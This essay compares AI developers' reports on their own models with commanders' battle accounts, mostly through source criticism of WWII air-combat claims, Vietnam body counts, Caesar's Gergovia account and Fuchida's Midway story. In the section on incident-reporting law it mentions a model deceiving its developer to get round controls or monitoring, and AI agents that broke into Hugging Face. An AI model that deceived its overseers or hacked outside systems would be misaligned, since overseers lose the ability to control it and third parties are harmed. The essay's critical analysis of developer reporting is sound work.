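# Reading AI developers' reports as military historians read commanders' accounts

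## What commanders and AI developers write about their own work

Commanders usually write the first account of their own battles. Military historians depend on these accounts but also distrust them, because commanders tend to overstate their successes and play down their failures. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) are now in a similar position. They run most of the tests on their own models, investigate most of the accidents those models cause, and write most of what the public reads about either. This raises the questions of whether developers report success and failure as commanders do, and whether the corrections historians apply to commanders' reports would also work on developers' reports.

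Historians use source criticism to decide how far to believe a record, asking who made it, when, for whom and on what knowledge. The answers vary a good deal between kinds of records, even when the same army or company produced them.

### The military records

A battle produces several kinds of records, which differ mainly in how far the writer was from the fighting. The combat claim is the closest. Pilots returning from a raid tell an intelligence officer how many aircraft they shot down, and headquarters uses the number to estimate what the enemy has left. Each unit also keeps a war diary, a daily log of moves, orders and casualties that its superiors use at the time and historians use later. Days or weeks after the fighting, the unit or its commander writes an after-action report, a connected account of the engagement that goes up the chain of command and is also meant to teach lessons.

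A senior commander sends the government a dispatch, a formal account of a campaign or battle, which the government may then publish. A communiqué is shorter and goes straight to the press, sometimes on the same evening, but its writer is several headquarters away from the fighting and has to consider public morale and what the enemy might learn.

The US Army has been frank about the weaknesses of these documents. Jessup and Coakley's *A Guide to the Study and Use of Military History* (1979) is a handbook for young officers. In its opening chapter, Maurice Matloff, then the Army's chief historian, wrote that the writer of any after-action report is "automatically suspect". People who describe their own unit's work play down mistakes, exaggerate successes and forget to credit others, even when they don't intend to deceive. Matloff added that censors may remove facts from communiqués and that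 rumours can get into official reports.

An official history is written years later by government historians with access to the government's files. James MacGregor Burns, who landed on the Pacific island of Saipan in 1944 as a US Army combat historian, recalls in *The Naked Truth of Battle* that the Prussians studied their campaigns to prepare for the next war, while the US War Department wanted to inform its soldiers and the nation as well as the high command. The department soon found that its archives were inadequate for such a history. One division's paperwork for a single week would fill a filing cabinet, yet the messages, field orders and operations reports left large gaps and often misled on the most vital questions. Burns calls them "truth in parade dress", and quotes the British general Sir Ian Hamilton, who said that by the morning after a battle its naked truths "have begun to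 get into their uniforms". Burns had an interest in criticizing the written records, since their shortcomings were the reason for having combat historians at all. But Matloff, who wrote for the institution that produced the records, had only a slightly better opinion of them.

The memoir usually comes last. Its author writes for the public and posterity, often with old quarrels in mind. Matloff advised doubting memoirs from the outset, even those based on a diary.

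### The developers' records

Developers produce a comparable set of documents, but they tend to publish much of it on the day a new model goes on sale. The shortest is the benchmark table. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score AI models, and the table lists the new model's scores, usually beside those of its rivals. Scores from tests the developer ran are called first-party results, and scores from anyone else are called third-party results. The table's main readers are customers and investors. It is the document most like the combat claim, because both give bare numbers from the party that benefits from them, although an outsider can often rerun a benchmark test, which is impossible with a battle.

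The developer also publishes a system card with the model, describing the model's tests, abilities and risks, sometimes over hundreds of pages. Researchers and regulators read it, and it corresponds roughly to the after-action report. In a risk report, the company makes its case for how much danger its models pose with their safeguards in place and why it thinks that level of danger is acceptable. Its readers include the company's leaders, who must decide whether to go ahead. An incident report covers an event in which an AI system did or nearly did harm, or acted outside its instructions. The launch announcement corresponds to the communiqué and presents a few favourable figures from the longer documents to customers and the press.

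An AI agent is a model that uses tools to act over many steps. The stored log of its reasoning and actions, called a transcript, is the counterpart of the war diary. It is better in one respect, because software writes it as the agent works, so no tired officer has to reconstruct the day from memory. But developers keep the transcripts and seldom publish them in full, so outsiders mostly see what developers choose to quote.

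An army's communiqués and after-action reports are written by different offices at different times, so a historian can check one against the other. When an AI developer releases a system card and a launch announcement together, the same people have probably worked on both, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is accurate.

Until recently, the incident report was the weakest part of the set. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, looked for a framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and found no information about one at any of them. It did find a series of detailed public reports on misuse, especially at Anthropic and OpenAI, describing how the company had caught hackers and propagandists using its models and banned their accounts. These reports are useful, but they describe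 other people's wrongdoing and the company's success in stopping it, which is easier to write about than a fault in the company's own model. The survey is now a year old, and both law and practice have changed since.

### What the law now requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires "frontier developers", those who train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. California was the first American state to require such reports. In the European Union, the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary Code of Practice shows them one way to comply, and the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets out its deadlines.

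| Rule | Event | Deadline for first report |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery |
| SB 53 | The same, with imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks | 5 days |
| EU Code | A death | 10 days |
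| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The European reporting deadline runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, though the Code allows for exceptional circumstances. After the first report, the company must provide an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report must include an analysis of the root cause and any connected pattern of near misses.

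California's SB 53 defines "incident" much more narrowly than the word suggests. It recognises four kinds. The first is unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their alteration or theft, if this results in death or bodily injury. The second is loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines by reference to more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth, the only one that requires no actual harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in 2026, the state said the event did not meet the threshold, as Pho reported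 in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). The European list, by contrast, includes cyberattacks whether or not anyone is hurt.

OpenAI then asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had earlier opposed, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). Singer, Ziosi and colleagues wrote in *Trust but Verify* (November 2026) that California had yet to secure, among other things, sufficient reporting of serious incidents. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws that cover incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

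Most of this reporting happens out of public view. The Office of Emergency Services takes incident reports through a confidential portal, described on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, and SB 53 exempts the reports from the state's public records law. The public will get an annual summary without names, starting in 2027. Large developers must also send the office regular confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Armies have likewise long written one account for higher headquarters and another for the newspapers. State officials, but not the public, can now compare an AI company's confidential and public accounts, at least for the few events that qualify.

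SB 53 covers some of the published documents. A developer must issue a transparency report before or at the release of a new frontier model, and may do so inside a system card. Developers with annual revenues above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets and some other information, but must explain the redactions as far as those concerns permit and keep the full text for five years. Compliance is already in dispute. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to publishing (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

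### How historians question a source

Thucydides, an Athenian general, wrote a history of the war between Athens and Sparta in the fifth century BC. He said that establishing the facts took a lot of work because eyewitnesses gave different accounts of the same events, some because they favoured one side and others because they remembered imperfectly (book 1, chapter 22).

His two causes reappear as two lists of questions in Langlois and Seignobos's *Introduction to the Study of History* (1898), which the online guide *Langlois et Seignobos* describes as the first comprehensive manual of history on the new scientific principles. The first list covers good faith, such as whether the author had a reason to mislead, and the second covers accuracy, such as whether the author was in a position to know. The two historians saw little need to separate the lists in practice, since a false statement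 misleads the reader equally whether the author lied or made a mistake. The distinction does matter under SB 53, which forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but excuses those that a developer made reasonably and in good faith. A system card could therefore be lawful even if it contains the kind of false statement a historian looks for.

The first step in assessing any document is to establish its origin. This is usually quick, because forgery is rare in modern archives and rarer still on a company's own website. Langlois and Seignobos warned against stopping there, because readers come to treat an authentic document as a true one, when authenticity guarantees only where it came from.

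An author's purpose takes longer to judge. Langlois and Seignobos thought that most official documents come from authors with a practical interest in deceiving, and they told critics to look beyond private gain to the group the author worked for. An officer may slant a report for the regiment's sake, and an engineer who owns no shares may still want the company to look careful. They were also wary of official forms, because a person who must fill in a blank and has little interest in the answer is inclined to write down what normally happens. Laws that prescribe the contents of an incident report will produce more reports, and some will probably have this fault.

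The next things to consider are when an account was written and what its writer knew. An observation is most exact when the observer records it at once, which is why Langlois and Seignobos treated memoirs as second-hand documents. They said nearly the same of a general's account of his own battle, because a general mostly passes on what his officers saw. They also noted that counts of the dead are often guesses. A chief executive who announces a model's abilities likewise relies on the teams who ran the tests, so it helps to ask what those teams could see.

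Counting witnesses does not settle the matter. Matloff, in Jessup and Coakley's guide, tells of an explosion on Wall Street in 1920. Eight of nine eyewitnesses remembered several vehicles in the block, and three of the eight were sure that a red motor truck had carried the bomb. The ninth, an army officer, had seen a small horse-drawn truck and one car, and was right. (An army handbook tells this story, and an army officer comes out of it well.)

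Witnesses corroborate one another only if they are independent. A hundred news articles that repeat a benchmark score from a launch announcement still amount to one result, reported by the developer. Langlois and Seignobos considered accounts certainly independent only if they appeared in different documents, by different authors who belonged to different groups and worked under different conditions. An outside evaluator who tests a model with the developer's tools and on the developer's terms meets only part of that standard.

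They also insisted on judging statements one at a time, because good and bad documents alike can contain both true and false statements. A system card, for example, may contain a correct score and a hopeful judgement about risk. Matloff calls this weighing of a document's contents internal criticism, and it matters most where no second source exists.

### What would count as a match

The comparison holds only if developers make the same kinds of error as commanders, in the same direction and for the same reasons. The fact that both groups make mistakes shows very little by itself.

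A commander or developer might count one success twice, or report a probable result as certain. If developers understated their scores about as often as they overstated them, they would be careless rather than biased in their own favor, and the comparison with commanders would fail. Developers' interests are also harder to identify. A commander seldom gains by reporting a defeat, but a developer may gain from an alarming incident report because it can advertise how capable a model is.

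How to correct an account depends on why it is wrong. If a pilot claims too many kills because the view was poor, the enemy's loss records correct the number, and rerunning a benchmark may likewise correct a score. But if the writer chose to leave something out, every printed figure can be correct, and the only remedy is access to the files.

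## How battle claims grow between the witness and headquarters

Air combat in the Second World War offers some of the best evidence on how battle claims go wrong, because both sides recorded the aircraft they lost and historians could later compare those records with the enemy's claims. A claim went from the airman to a debriefing officer, then to headquarters and often to the press. Along the way it could grow through honest mistakes, the prospect of a reward, or deliberate exaggeration.

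### One raid followed up the chain

On 9 October 1942 the US Eighth Air Force, based in England, sent 108 heavy bombers against factories at Lille in occupied France. German fighters attacked in strength, and the returning crews claimed 56 of them destroyed, 26 probably destroyed and 20 damaged. The US official history, *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, traces these figures up the chain of command and compares them with German Air Ministry returns. The returns list one fighter destroyed and none damaged in the action, plus one other loss that day that the fighting might have caused indirectly. The ministry used the returns to work out how many replacement aircraft it needed, so a unit that hid its losses would have been left short of aircraft.

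A claim began with a gunner who fired at a fighter and saw it fall away. With a narrow view and other fighters attacking, he could seldom watch it long enough to see whether its pilot recovered. N. Whatley, writing in 1964 about ancient battles, observed that people in a fight are too excited and tense to judge events in proportion, and that nobody can know what is happening in every part of it (reprinted in Laudator Temporis Acti, *The Fog of War*, 2022). The gunner could also expect a decoration for his first kill, which gave him no reason to doubt that his own bullets had done the damage. A reward can distort a report without anyone lying, because it affects what the witness believes.

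Gunners in neighbouring bombers often fired at the same fighter. If it appeared to go down, each was likely to claim it, so one real loss could become a dozen in the final report.

An intelligence officer questioned the crews after they landed and could have caught the duplicates. But as late as August 1942, the manual for these interviews did not suggest asking whether other bombers had been firing at the same fighter. This may be because the school that trained the officers had drawn heavily on the practices of Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF), which had little experience with daylight bomber battles over Europe. After a raid on 1 October, the officers questioned the crews a second time and still thought the claims were too high.

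Headquarters then added up the reports. The Lille total of 102 fighters destroyed, probably destroyed or damaged came to more than 15 percent of the estimated German fighter strength in western Europe. British intelligence thought that no more than 60 German fighters could have reached the bombers. By 24 October the Americans had cut the number destroyed from 56 to 25, but they had raised the number probably destroyed to 38 and the number damaged to 44, so the total rose to 107. Staff seem to have downgraded doubtful claims more readily than they rejected them. A further review in January 1943 left 21 destroyed, still at least ten times the real figure.

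Leaders of the Eighth Air Force also wanted to show that bombers could attack by day and defend themselves, and their share of future aircraft depended on it. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* finds it hard to avoid the conclusion that this wish influenced the early estimates at every level, from the crews to headquarters, but it attributes most of the error to an honest failure to solve a difficult problem. As an official history, it may be generous to the air force, although it does print the German figures. In Washington, air force headquarters took Lille as convincing evidence that bombers in strong formation could operate without fighter escort. The bombers' low losses gave that view some support, but the supposed heavy losses of German fighters did not.

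President Roosevelt repeated the Lille claims in a broadcast to the American public. Such announcements seldom distinguished "destroyed" from "probably destroyed" or mentioned the doubts of the officers who had done the counting. In August 1943 American headquarters in London announced that its airmen had destroyed a record 307 German fighters on 17 August, during raids on Regensburg and Schweinfurt. German records show 40 fighters lost. Wanganui Chronicle's *Record U.S. "Bag"* (1943), a New Zealand newspaper report of the announcement, lists 140 claims by the bombers on one raid, 147 by those on the other and 20 by the escorting fighters. It gives no separate figure for probables.

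The same announcement put American losses at 59 bombers, and American records show 60. Headquarters was almost exactly right about its own losses, which it could check by counting the bombers that returned, but it overstated the enemy's nearly eightfold. This looks more like error than propaganda, though headquarters may have been accurate about its own losses because the Germans had the wrecks and could have exposed a false figure.

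Germany offers a clearer case of deliberate inflation. From mid-1943 through 1944, the armed forces' daily bulletin often overstated Allied bomber losses, by up to a factor of two. The higher figures appeared only in the bulletin, and the Luftwaffe, the German air force, did not use them when it credited pilots with victories. Honest confusion in the air cannot explain why an organization's public figure is higher than its internal one. Outsiders can make this comparison only if they eventually see both figures.

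### Measuring the exaggeration

The overclaim ratio is the number of losses claimed divided by the number the other side actually suffered. A ratio of 1 means the claimed total was correct. On 18 August 1940, during the Battle of Britain, the RAF claimed 144 German aircraft and the Germans lost 69, so the ratio was about 2.1.

| Engagement | Claimant | Claimed | Lost | Ratio | Where the claimant fought |
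|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of Britain, July–October 1940 | RAF | 2,692 | 1,733 | 1.6 | Over its own side |
| 18 August 1940 | RAF | 144 | 69 | 2.1 | Over its own side |
| 18 August 1940 | Luftwaffe | 147 | 68 | 2.2 | Over the enemy |
| 15 September 1940 | RAF | 185 | 60 | 3.1 | Over its own side |
| Sweeps over Europe, June–December 1941 | RAF | 711 | 103 (two main German units only) | At most 6.9 | Over the enemy |
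| Lille, 9 October 1942 | US bombers | 56 | 1 or 2 | 28 to 56 | Over the enemy |
| Bremen, 17 April 1943 | US bombers | 63 | 2 | 31.5 | Over the enemy |
| Regensburg and Schweinfurt, 17 August 1943 | US bombers and escort | 307 | 40 | 7.7 | Over the enemy |
| Regensburg and Schweinfurt, 17 August 1943 | Luftwaffe (bombers only) | 101 | 60 | 1.7 | Over its own side |

The figure of 185 for 15 September 1940 combines 176 aircraft credited to fighters and at least nine credited to anti-aircraft guns, according to Pen and Sword's *WWII*, a publisher's anniversary page. The 1941 comparison is incomplete because 103 covers only the two main German fighter wings that the RAF met. If other German units had lost another 50 fighters between them, the ratio of claims to losses would fall to 4.6. The RAF lost 411 fighters in these sweeps, so its commanders could believe that they were winning by 711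 to 411 when they had probably lost far more aircraft than they destroyed.

For the raid on Bremen, the American Air Museum lists 63 German fighters claimed destroyed, but German records show two destroyed and nine damaged. That is 31.5 claims for each fighter destroyed. A ratio based on so few losses is unstable, and one more destroyed fighter would have cut it to 21. The ratio cannot be calculated when there were no losses, as in a March 1943 fight between Japanese fighters and British and Australian ones, in which each side claimed three victories and neither lost an aircraft.

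A ratio for a whole campaign is steadier but can hide errors in opposite directions. UK Parliament's *Battle of Britain Enemy Losses* records a British minister's correction of the battle's figures in 1947. The RAF had claimed fewer victories than it won in the opening and closing phases, when fewer aircraft fought, and far too many when large forces were fighting day after day. Pilots' desire for medals was presumably the same throughout, so the pattern suggests that confusion mattered more than ambition. It isn't conclusive, because public interest was also greatest when the fighting was heaviest, and that may have encouraged exaggeration.

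Air Chief Marshal Sir Hugh Dowding, who led the RAF's fighters in the battle, defended the figures in a despatch he wrote in August 1941. The Gazette, the British government's official journal, published it after the war. Dowding (1946), in *The Battle of Britain*, disclaimed exact accuracy and acknowledged the main weakness, that two fighters sometimes fired at the same aircraft without knowing it. But he counted only claims recorded as certain, and he argued that some aircraft listed as "probably destroyed" or "damaged" must have failed to get home, which would balance the excess. The argument is sensible, and nobody could test it in 1941, but German records later showed that the RAF's total was 959 too high. Even if every damaged German aircraft counted as a loss, the total would be 2,376, against 2,692 claimed. Dowding called the German claims "ludicrous", yet on 18 August 1940 the two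 sides had exaggerated by almost the same factor.

### Whether wrecks keep claims honest

If the chance to inspect wrecks restrains claims, the side fighting over its own territory should have the lower ratio of claims to actual kills. Several comparisons fit. The RAF's ratio was 1.6 over Britain in 1940 and perhaps four times that over occupied Europe in 1941. Over Germany on 17 August 1943, the American ratio was 7.7, while the German ratio for bombers was only 1.7.

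But other things differed too. German pilots were claiming large bombers, whereas most American claims came from bomber gunners, many of whom could fire at the same small fighter at once. On 18 August 1940, when fighter pilots made many of the claims on both sides, the RAF's home advantage made almost no difference. In the first four days of the battle of Kursk in July 1943, Soviet forces claimed 878 German aircraft, 9.1 times the 97 that the Germans lost, although the battle was over ground the Soviets were defending.

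The ratio seems to rise over enemy territory, but access to wrecks is probably only one of the causes. Access also helps only if someone counts the wrecks before the number is announced. A search the following week comes too late for a daily total announced within hours of the fighting.

### Confirmation rules and why they leaked

Air forces knew that their airmen overclaimed and wrote rules to prevent it. After Lille, the Eighth Air Force began to draw diagrams of combats that had led to claims, and on 5 January 1943 it issued strict definitions. A fighter counted as destroyed if a witness saw it go down completely enveloped in flames, but not if flames were only coming from the engine. It also counted if it broke up in the air, if it lost a whole wing or tail, or if it was single-engined and the pilot baled out. Losing a wheel was not enough, because the Americans knew from their own badly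 damaged aircraft how much damage a plane could survive.

When staff reviewed all earlier claims under these rules, the number claimed as destroyed fell from 223 to 89, and the number claimed as "probably destroyed" rose from 88 to 140. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* reports that the new figures satisfied many critics but were still too high. The reviewed claims for Lille and one other raid totaled 42 destroyed, when the true figure was possibly three and certainly no more than seven.

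The new rules defined the categories more precisely but did not improve the gunner's view, and precise categories do little good if the observer cannot tell which one applies. Every test still depended on what someone in the formation had seen, and the bombers flew home without examining anything on the ground. The Bremen claims, among the worst in the table, came more than three months after the new definitions.

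German rules for confirming a victory looked tougher. A pilot needed gun-camera film or a witness who had seen the enemy aircraft hit the ground or explode, or its pilot bale out. A special staff examined the claims, and officials routinely investigated crash sites on German territory. *Killer Incentives* (Ager, Bursztyn and colleagues, 2022), a study of more than 5,000 German fighter pilots, reports that many claims failed. Heinz Knoke, for example, received credit for 33 victories and claimed another 19 without success.

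Knoke's record was not typical of the system. Caldwell and Muller, in *The Luftwaffe over Germany* (2007), found that until the system broke down in 1945, the authorities confirmed, or judged ready for confirmation, about 90 percent of the claims they received. The authorities would have had to reject four in ten of the 101 bombers claimed on 17 August 1943 to reach the 60 actually lost.

The witness requirement was a weak point. The witness could be the pilot's own wingman or another member of the squadron, who had seen the same confused fight and shared the squadron's interest in a high score. Langlois and Seignobos would not have counted the two men as independent. Some pilots also repeatedly submitted claims without witnesses, and some of these were accepted, particularly if the pilot already had a high score and his reputation could stand in for evidence.

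Sometimes the rules for crediting victories inflated the total even when nobody made a mistake. In the First World War, the US Army Air Service let several airmen each take credit for a shared victory, so it credited individuals with 1,513 victories for 832 destroyed aircraft and balloons. Anyone who added up the airmen's scores to estimate German losses would have overestimated them by a factor of 1.8.

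### What rewards did

German pilots competed for medals that required ever higher scores, and for a mention in the same daily bulletin that exaggerated bomber losses. The study of the pilots found no sign that the bulletin distorted individual scores. The rivalry was so personal that when the air force's commander, Hermann Göring, summoned the ace Werner Mölders to Berlin for three days, Mölders agreed to go only if his rival Adolf Galland was grounded for just as long. Göring consented.

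Ager and colleagues compared pilots' victories and deaths in normal months with those in months when the bulletin honoured a former squadron mate. In normal months, these pilots averaged 0.7 confirmed victories, and 2.7 percent of them died. In the month of a mention, they averaged 1.4 victories, and more than 4.1 percent died. To check whether something else had caused the increase, the researchers also looked at former squadron mates of pilots who were similarly successful but had not been mentioned, and found no such jump.

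Pilots could have responded to the reward by fighting harder or by claiming more freely. The deaths show that they did fight harder, since deaths can't be inflated the way claims can, and a small set of surviving flight logs also shows more combat missions after a mention. But the victories in the study are claims that the Luftwaffe confirmed, and the researchers did not check them against Allied losses, so some of the increase could still be overclaiming. A reward can improve performance and also make the measure of it less accurate, and the score alone doesn't show how much of each has happened.

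### When the count becomes the measure of success

The Eighth Air Force used its claims for publicity, but its planners also needed to know how many fighters Germany had left, so headquarters had a reason to want lower and more accurate figures. That reason disappears when superiors judge a commander by the count.

In the Vietnam War the US Army had no advancing front line to measure progress by, and it relied heavily on the body count, the number of enemy dead that units reported after each action. Gartner and Myers, in *Body Counts and "Success" in the Vietnam and Korean Wars* (1995), argue that the army had also turned to counting enemy dead in Korea, once the front stopped moving and captured ground no longer showed who was winning. On their account, the army adopted the count because it lacked a better measure, which also meant that it had little to check the count against.

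Douglas Kinnard, a retired brigadier general, surveyed army generals who had held command in Vietnam and published the results in *The War Managers* (1977). Only 2 percent thought the body count a valid way to measure progress, and 61 percent said that units often inflated it. Historians usually give extra weight to a statement that harms the person who makes it, and these generals were describing figures that their own commands had passed up. But they answered after the war had gone badly, when a discredited statistic was convenient to blame. The survey also can't show how much the counts were inflated, because it collected opinions and there is no reliable record of enemy dead to compare the counts with.

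After Lille, a staff officer who struck out a gunner's duplicate claim improved the Eighth Air Force's intelligence, but in Vietnam, an officer who cut a subordinate's body count also made his own unit and his superior's look less successful. When everyone in the chain benefits from the same number, more levels of review may do very little to make it more accurate.

### Routine false reports

Officers also file false reports on routine matters that involve no medals or enemy dead. In *Lying to Ourselves* (2015), Leonard Wong and Stephen Gerras of the US Army War College described how the Army had imposed more training and paperwork than units could complete. An earlier study had found that company commanders faced 297 days' worth of mandatory requirements in a year with 256 available training days. Superiors would not accept a report that requirements were unmet, so many officers certified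 work that nobody had done.

The officers talked about "checking the box" and rarely called this lying. Wong and Gerras argue that such phrases and constant repetition had made officers less aware that an ethical question was involved. Some of the false reports came from war zones. One officer described changing the distance between a soldier and a roadside bomb in an injury report, so that superiors would not insist on an evacuation.

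Their evidence comes from discussions with officers, so it cannot show what share of Army reports is false. It is still valuable because the officers were admitting to misconduct and the Army's own college published the result. These reports hide shortfalls rather than invent victories, so the overclaim ratio misses the fault, and headquarters then plans as if the requirements could be met.

### Bad news that headquarters would not believe

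A headquarters can also block an accurate report of failure. American submarine captains in the Pacific complained that their torpedoes ran too deep or failed to explode. The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for the torpedoes, blamed the captains' shooting. Both sides had an interest in the answer, since the failures would embarrass whoever was at fault.

The captains' reports could not easily settle the matter, because some faults were hard to recognize. Alden, a retired naval officer who served on three submarine patrols in the Pacific, points out that a torpedo that exploded too early, close to its target, could look like a direct hit. The captain would then report a success, which would suggest that the torpedo worked. A torpedo that passed under a ship without exploding looked like a miss, which was what the bureau's explanation predicted. A captain's honest mistake could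 therefore inflate the record of sinkings and hide the defect.

The bureau's distrust had some basis. Alden found that submariners tended to be too optimistic, and that scores of patrol reports claimed damage on very weak evidence, such as explosions the crew had heard but not seen. But the bureau, unlike a captain in the middle of an attack, could have fired torpedoes under controlled conditions, where a captain's aim did not matter.

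The Navy applied its scepticism unevenly. When the submarine force's analysts compiled a list of attacks, they accepted reported hits without corroboration from Japanese sources, while the bureau resisted the same captains' reports of failures. A historian would normally give more credit to a captain who admits a failure than to one who claims a hit. That rule needs some care here, because a captain who blamed the torpedo was admitting a failure and excusing it in the same report.

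## How commanders explain their failures afterwards

Airmen who overclaimed usually did so within hours of landing, while still unsure what they had seen. A general who explains a defeat in a memoir has had months or years to think, knows how the war turned out, and can choose which events to describe, so confusion is a weaker excuse for him. His explanations are also harder to correct than an airman's count of aircraft shot down, because they mostly concern what he intended, what he ordered and how close he came to winning.

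Commanders in very different wars have explained their failures in the same few ways. How long readers believed these explanations depended largely on who else had kept a record and whether anyone read it.

### Caesar blames his soldiers

In 52 BC Julius Caesar attacked Gergovia, a hill town held by the Gallic leader Vercingetorix, and failed to take it. He described the battle in his *Gallic War*, referring to himself in the third person. In the translation in Clare Hall's *Text selections from Caesar BG 2023* (2023), he sees that the Gauls have left their camp unoccupied, warns his officers not to let the men advance too far, and sends the legions up the slope. They quickly capture three camps. Caesar, who "had achieved what he intended", orders the retreat. The Tenth Legion, which he is with, halts at once.

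A wide gully kept the other legions from hearing the trumpet. Their officers tried to hold them back, but the men hoped for a quick victory and ran on to the town wall, where the Gauls gathered in large numbers and drove them down the hill. By Caesar's count, the Romans lost 46 centurions and almost 700 soldiers.

The next day Caesar assembled the army and rebuked the men for deciding for themselves how far to advance and for not halting at the signal. Earlier in his account, he says that a gully kept most of them from hearing it. He left the gully out of his speech, though he could still fairly complain that the men had ignored their officers. He also told them that they had lost because of the ground, not the enemy's courage. Throughout the account, Caesar gives the right warning, stops at the right moment and sends for reinforcements in time, and other people make all the mistakes.

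Caesar did little of the blaming in his own voice. Lydia Spielberg, in a chapter of Scott's *Studies in Contemporary Historiography* (2023), discusses Marcus Petronius, a centurion who tells his men as he is dying at the town gate that his desire for glory led them into danger. He orders them back to their legion and is killed covering their escape. The *Gallic War* has only seven passages of direct speech, and three of them belong to Caesar's centurions and standard-bearers. Spielberg argues that readers took such men for plain speakers and independent witnesses, so Petronius could confess and Caesar could appear merely to agree with him. But Caesar wrote Petronius's words as well as his own, and Petronius was dead, so a historian who follows Langlois and Seignobos would count the two men as one witness.

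Caesar had a lot to lose, because his enemies in Rome wanted to recall him from Gaul and prosecute him, and he planned to stand again for consul, the highest elected office. Balsdon (1957), in *The Veracity of Caesar*, suggests that he published the books on Gaul in 51 or 50 BC, in time to remind voters of his achievements. Many of those voters had served under him or had letters from relatives on his staff. That would have discouraged him from blatant invention, but less from slanting the account of his intentions, since a soldier at the foot of the wall could not know when, or whether, his general had decided to stop.

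The Roman historian Asinius Pollio thought Caesar's memoirs were careless and not strictly truthful, according to Suetonius's *The Life of Julius Caesar*, written about AD 120. Pollio believed that Caesar had been too ready to accept what others told him about their own actions, and had misreported his own, either deliberately or because he forgot. Balsdon notes that Pollio made the complaint after Caesar's death, when it took no great courage, and gave no examples. The complaint therefore gives reason to distrust the memoirs in general, but does not show what was wrong with the account of Gergovia.

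Balsdon thought Caesar had clearly played down the defeat, but found very little outside evidence to check him against. More than 900 letters survive in the correspondence of the statesman Cicero, and only one episode in them damages Caesar's credibility. In his book on the civil war, Caesar wrote that he had released a captured officer, Magius, to suggest a meeting to his rival Pompey, and that Magius never came back. A letter Caesar wrote at the time shows that Magius did come back, with proposals from Pompey. Balsdon concluded that Caesar did not lie about this but left out part of the story. The book also omits a serious mutiny by the Ninth Legion, which later historians recorded. Balsdon had no doubt that Caesar left it out on purpose.

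The letter is useful because Caesar wrote it before he knew how the talks would end or which version he would need. Nobody has found a comparable document for Gergovia. In his nineteenth-century *History of Rome*, reproduced on the website Ellopos, Theodor Mommsen still writes that the leading legions did not hear the signal, or did not wish to hear it, though he plainly calls the battle a defeat. Caesar's explanation has lasted two thousand years mainly because no other witness left an account good enough to replace it.

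### Fuchida and the five minutes at Midway

A commander who cannot deny a defeat can still claim that he almost won. On 4 June 1942, near Midway Atoll in the Pacific, American dive bombers fatally damaged three Japanese aircraft carriers within minutes, and Japan lost a fourth later. According to HistoryNet's review of a later book on the battle, Americans came to know a version in which the bombers arrived just before the Japanese could launch a devastating strike of their own. This version owed much to Mitsuo Fuchida, the aviator who had led the attack on Pearl Harbor and was aboard the flagship *Akagi* at Midway. His book appeared in English in 1955.

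The wargaming blog post *divebombers mr rico zillions of em* (Wargamespace, 2014) sums up his case as two pieces of bad luck: a scout seaplane took off half an hour late, so the Japanese found the American fleet too late, and the American bombers struck when the Japanese planes were minutes from taking off.

In *Doctrine Matters* (2001), Jonathan Parshall, David Dickson and Anthony Tully tested the second claim by working out how long a Japanese carrier needed to launch a strike. Japanese hangars were enclosed and had no natural ventilation, so crews could not warm up engines below deck as the Americans did. They had to bring each plane up by lift, at about one a minute, then warm up the engines for at least 15 minutes. They also had to position the planes, brief the pilots and make final checks. Crews could do some of these jobs at the same time, but preparing 21 aircraft still took about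 40 minutes, and launching them took another five to ten.

The deck had to be free of other traffic for most of that time, and on *Akagi* it seldom was. American attacks had been coming since seven in the morning, and the ship kept launching and landing fighters to defend the fleet. A carrier of that period could not land aircraft while others stood ready at the after end of the deck. *Akagi* landed two fighters at 9:51 and three more at 10:10, and a bomb fatally damaged her at about 10:25. Even if her crew had started bringing up the strike planes as soon as the last fighter landed, the first could not have taken off before about 10:50.

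Other evidence agrees with the timetable. American B-17 bombers had photographed three of the carriers soon after eight o'clock, and the pictures show a few fighters on deck and no strike aircraft. The pilot who led the attack on *Akagi* remembered seeing only fighters. Japan's official war history, published from the 1970s, places every carrier's attack aircraft in the hangars. These sources are nearly as independent as Langlois and Seignobos asked, since they include Japanese flight records, enemy photographs and an enemy pilot's recollection.

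Fuchida's story may have had some basis. According to Parshall and colleagues, Vice Admiral Chuichi Nagumo, who commanded the carriers, expected the strike to be ready at 11:00 but hoped for 10:30 if everything went well. The bombs fell five minutes before 10:30, but the hangars were still full, so the strike could not have been ready by then.

Fuchida and others had reputations to protect. Parshall and colleagues name him among the experienced air officers around Nagumo, who would have advised the admiral on flight operations. If five minutes and a late seaplane decided the battle, Japan lost through bad luck, and nobody needed to ask whether the staff had planned badly or whether Japanese carriers took too long to launch a strike. The story also pleased the winners, because it made their victory seem miraculous. HistoryNet's *Midway Inquest*, a review of another book on the battle, credits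 Parshall and Tully with showing that the odds had been much more even than the usual story allowed. Winners who like to believe they barely survived will seldom dispute a losing officer's claim that his side nearly won.

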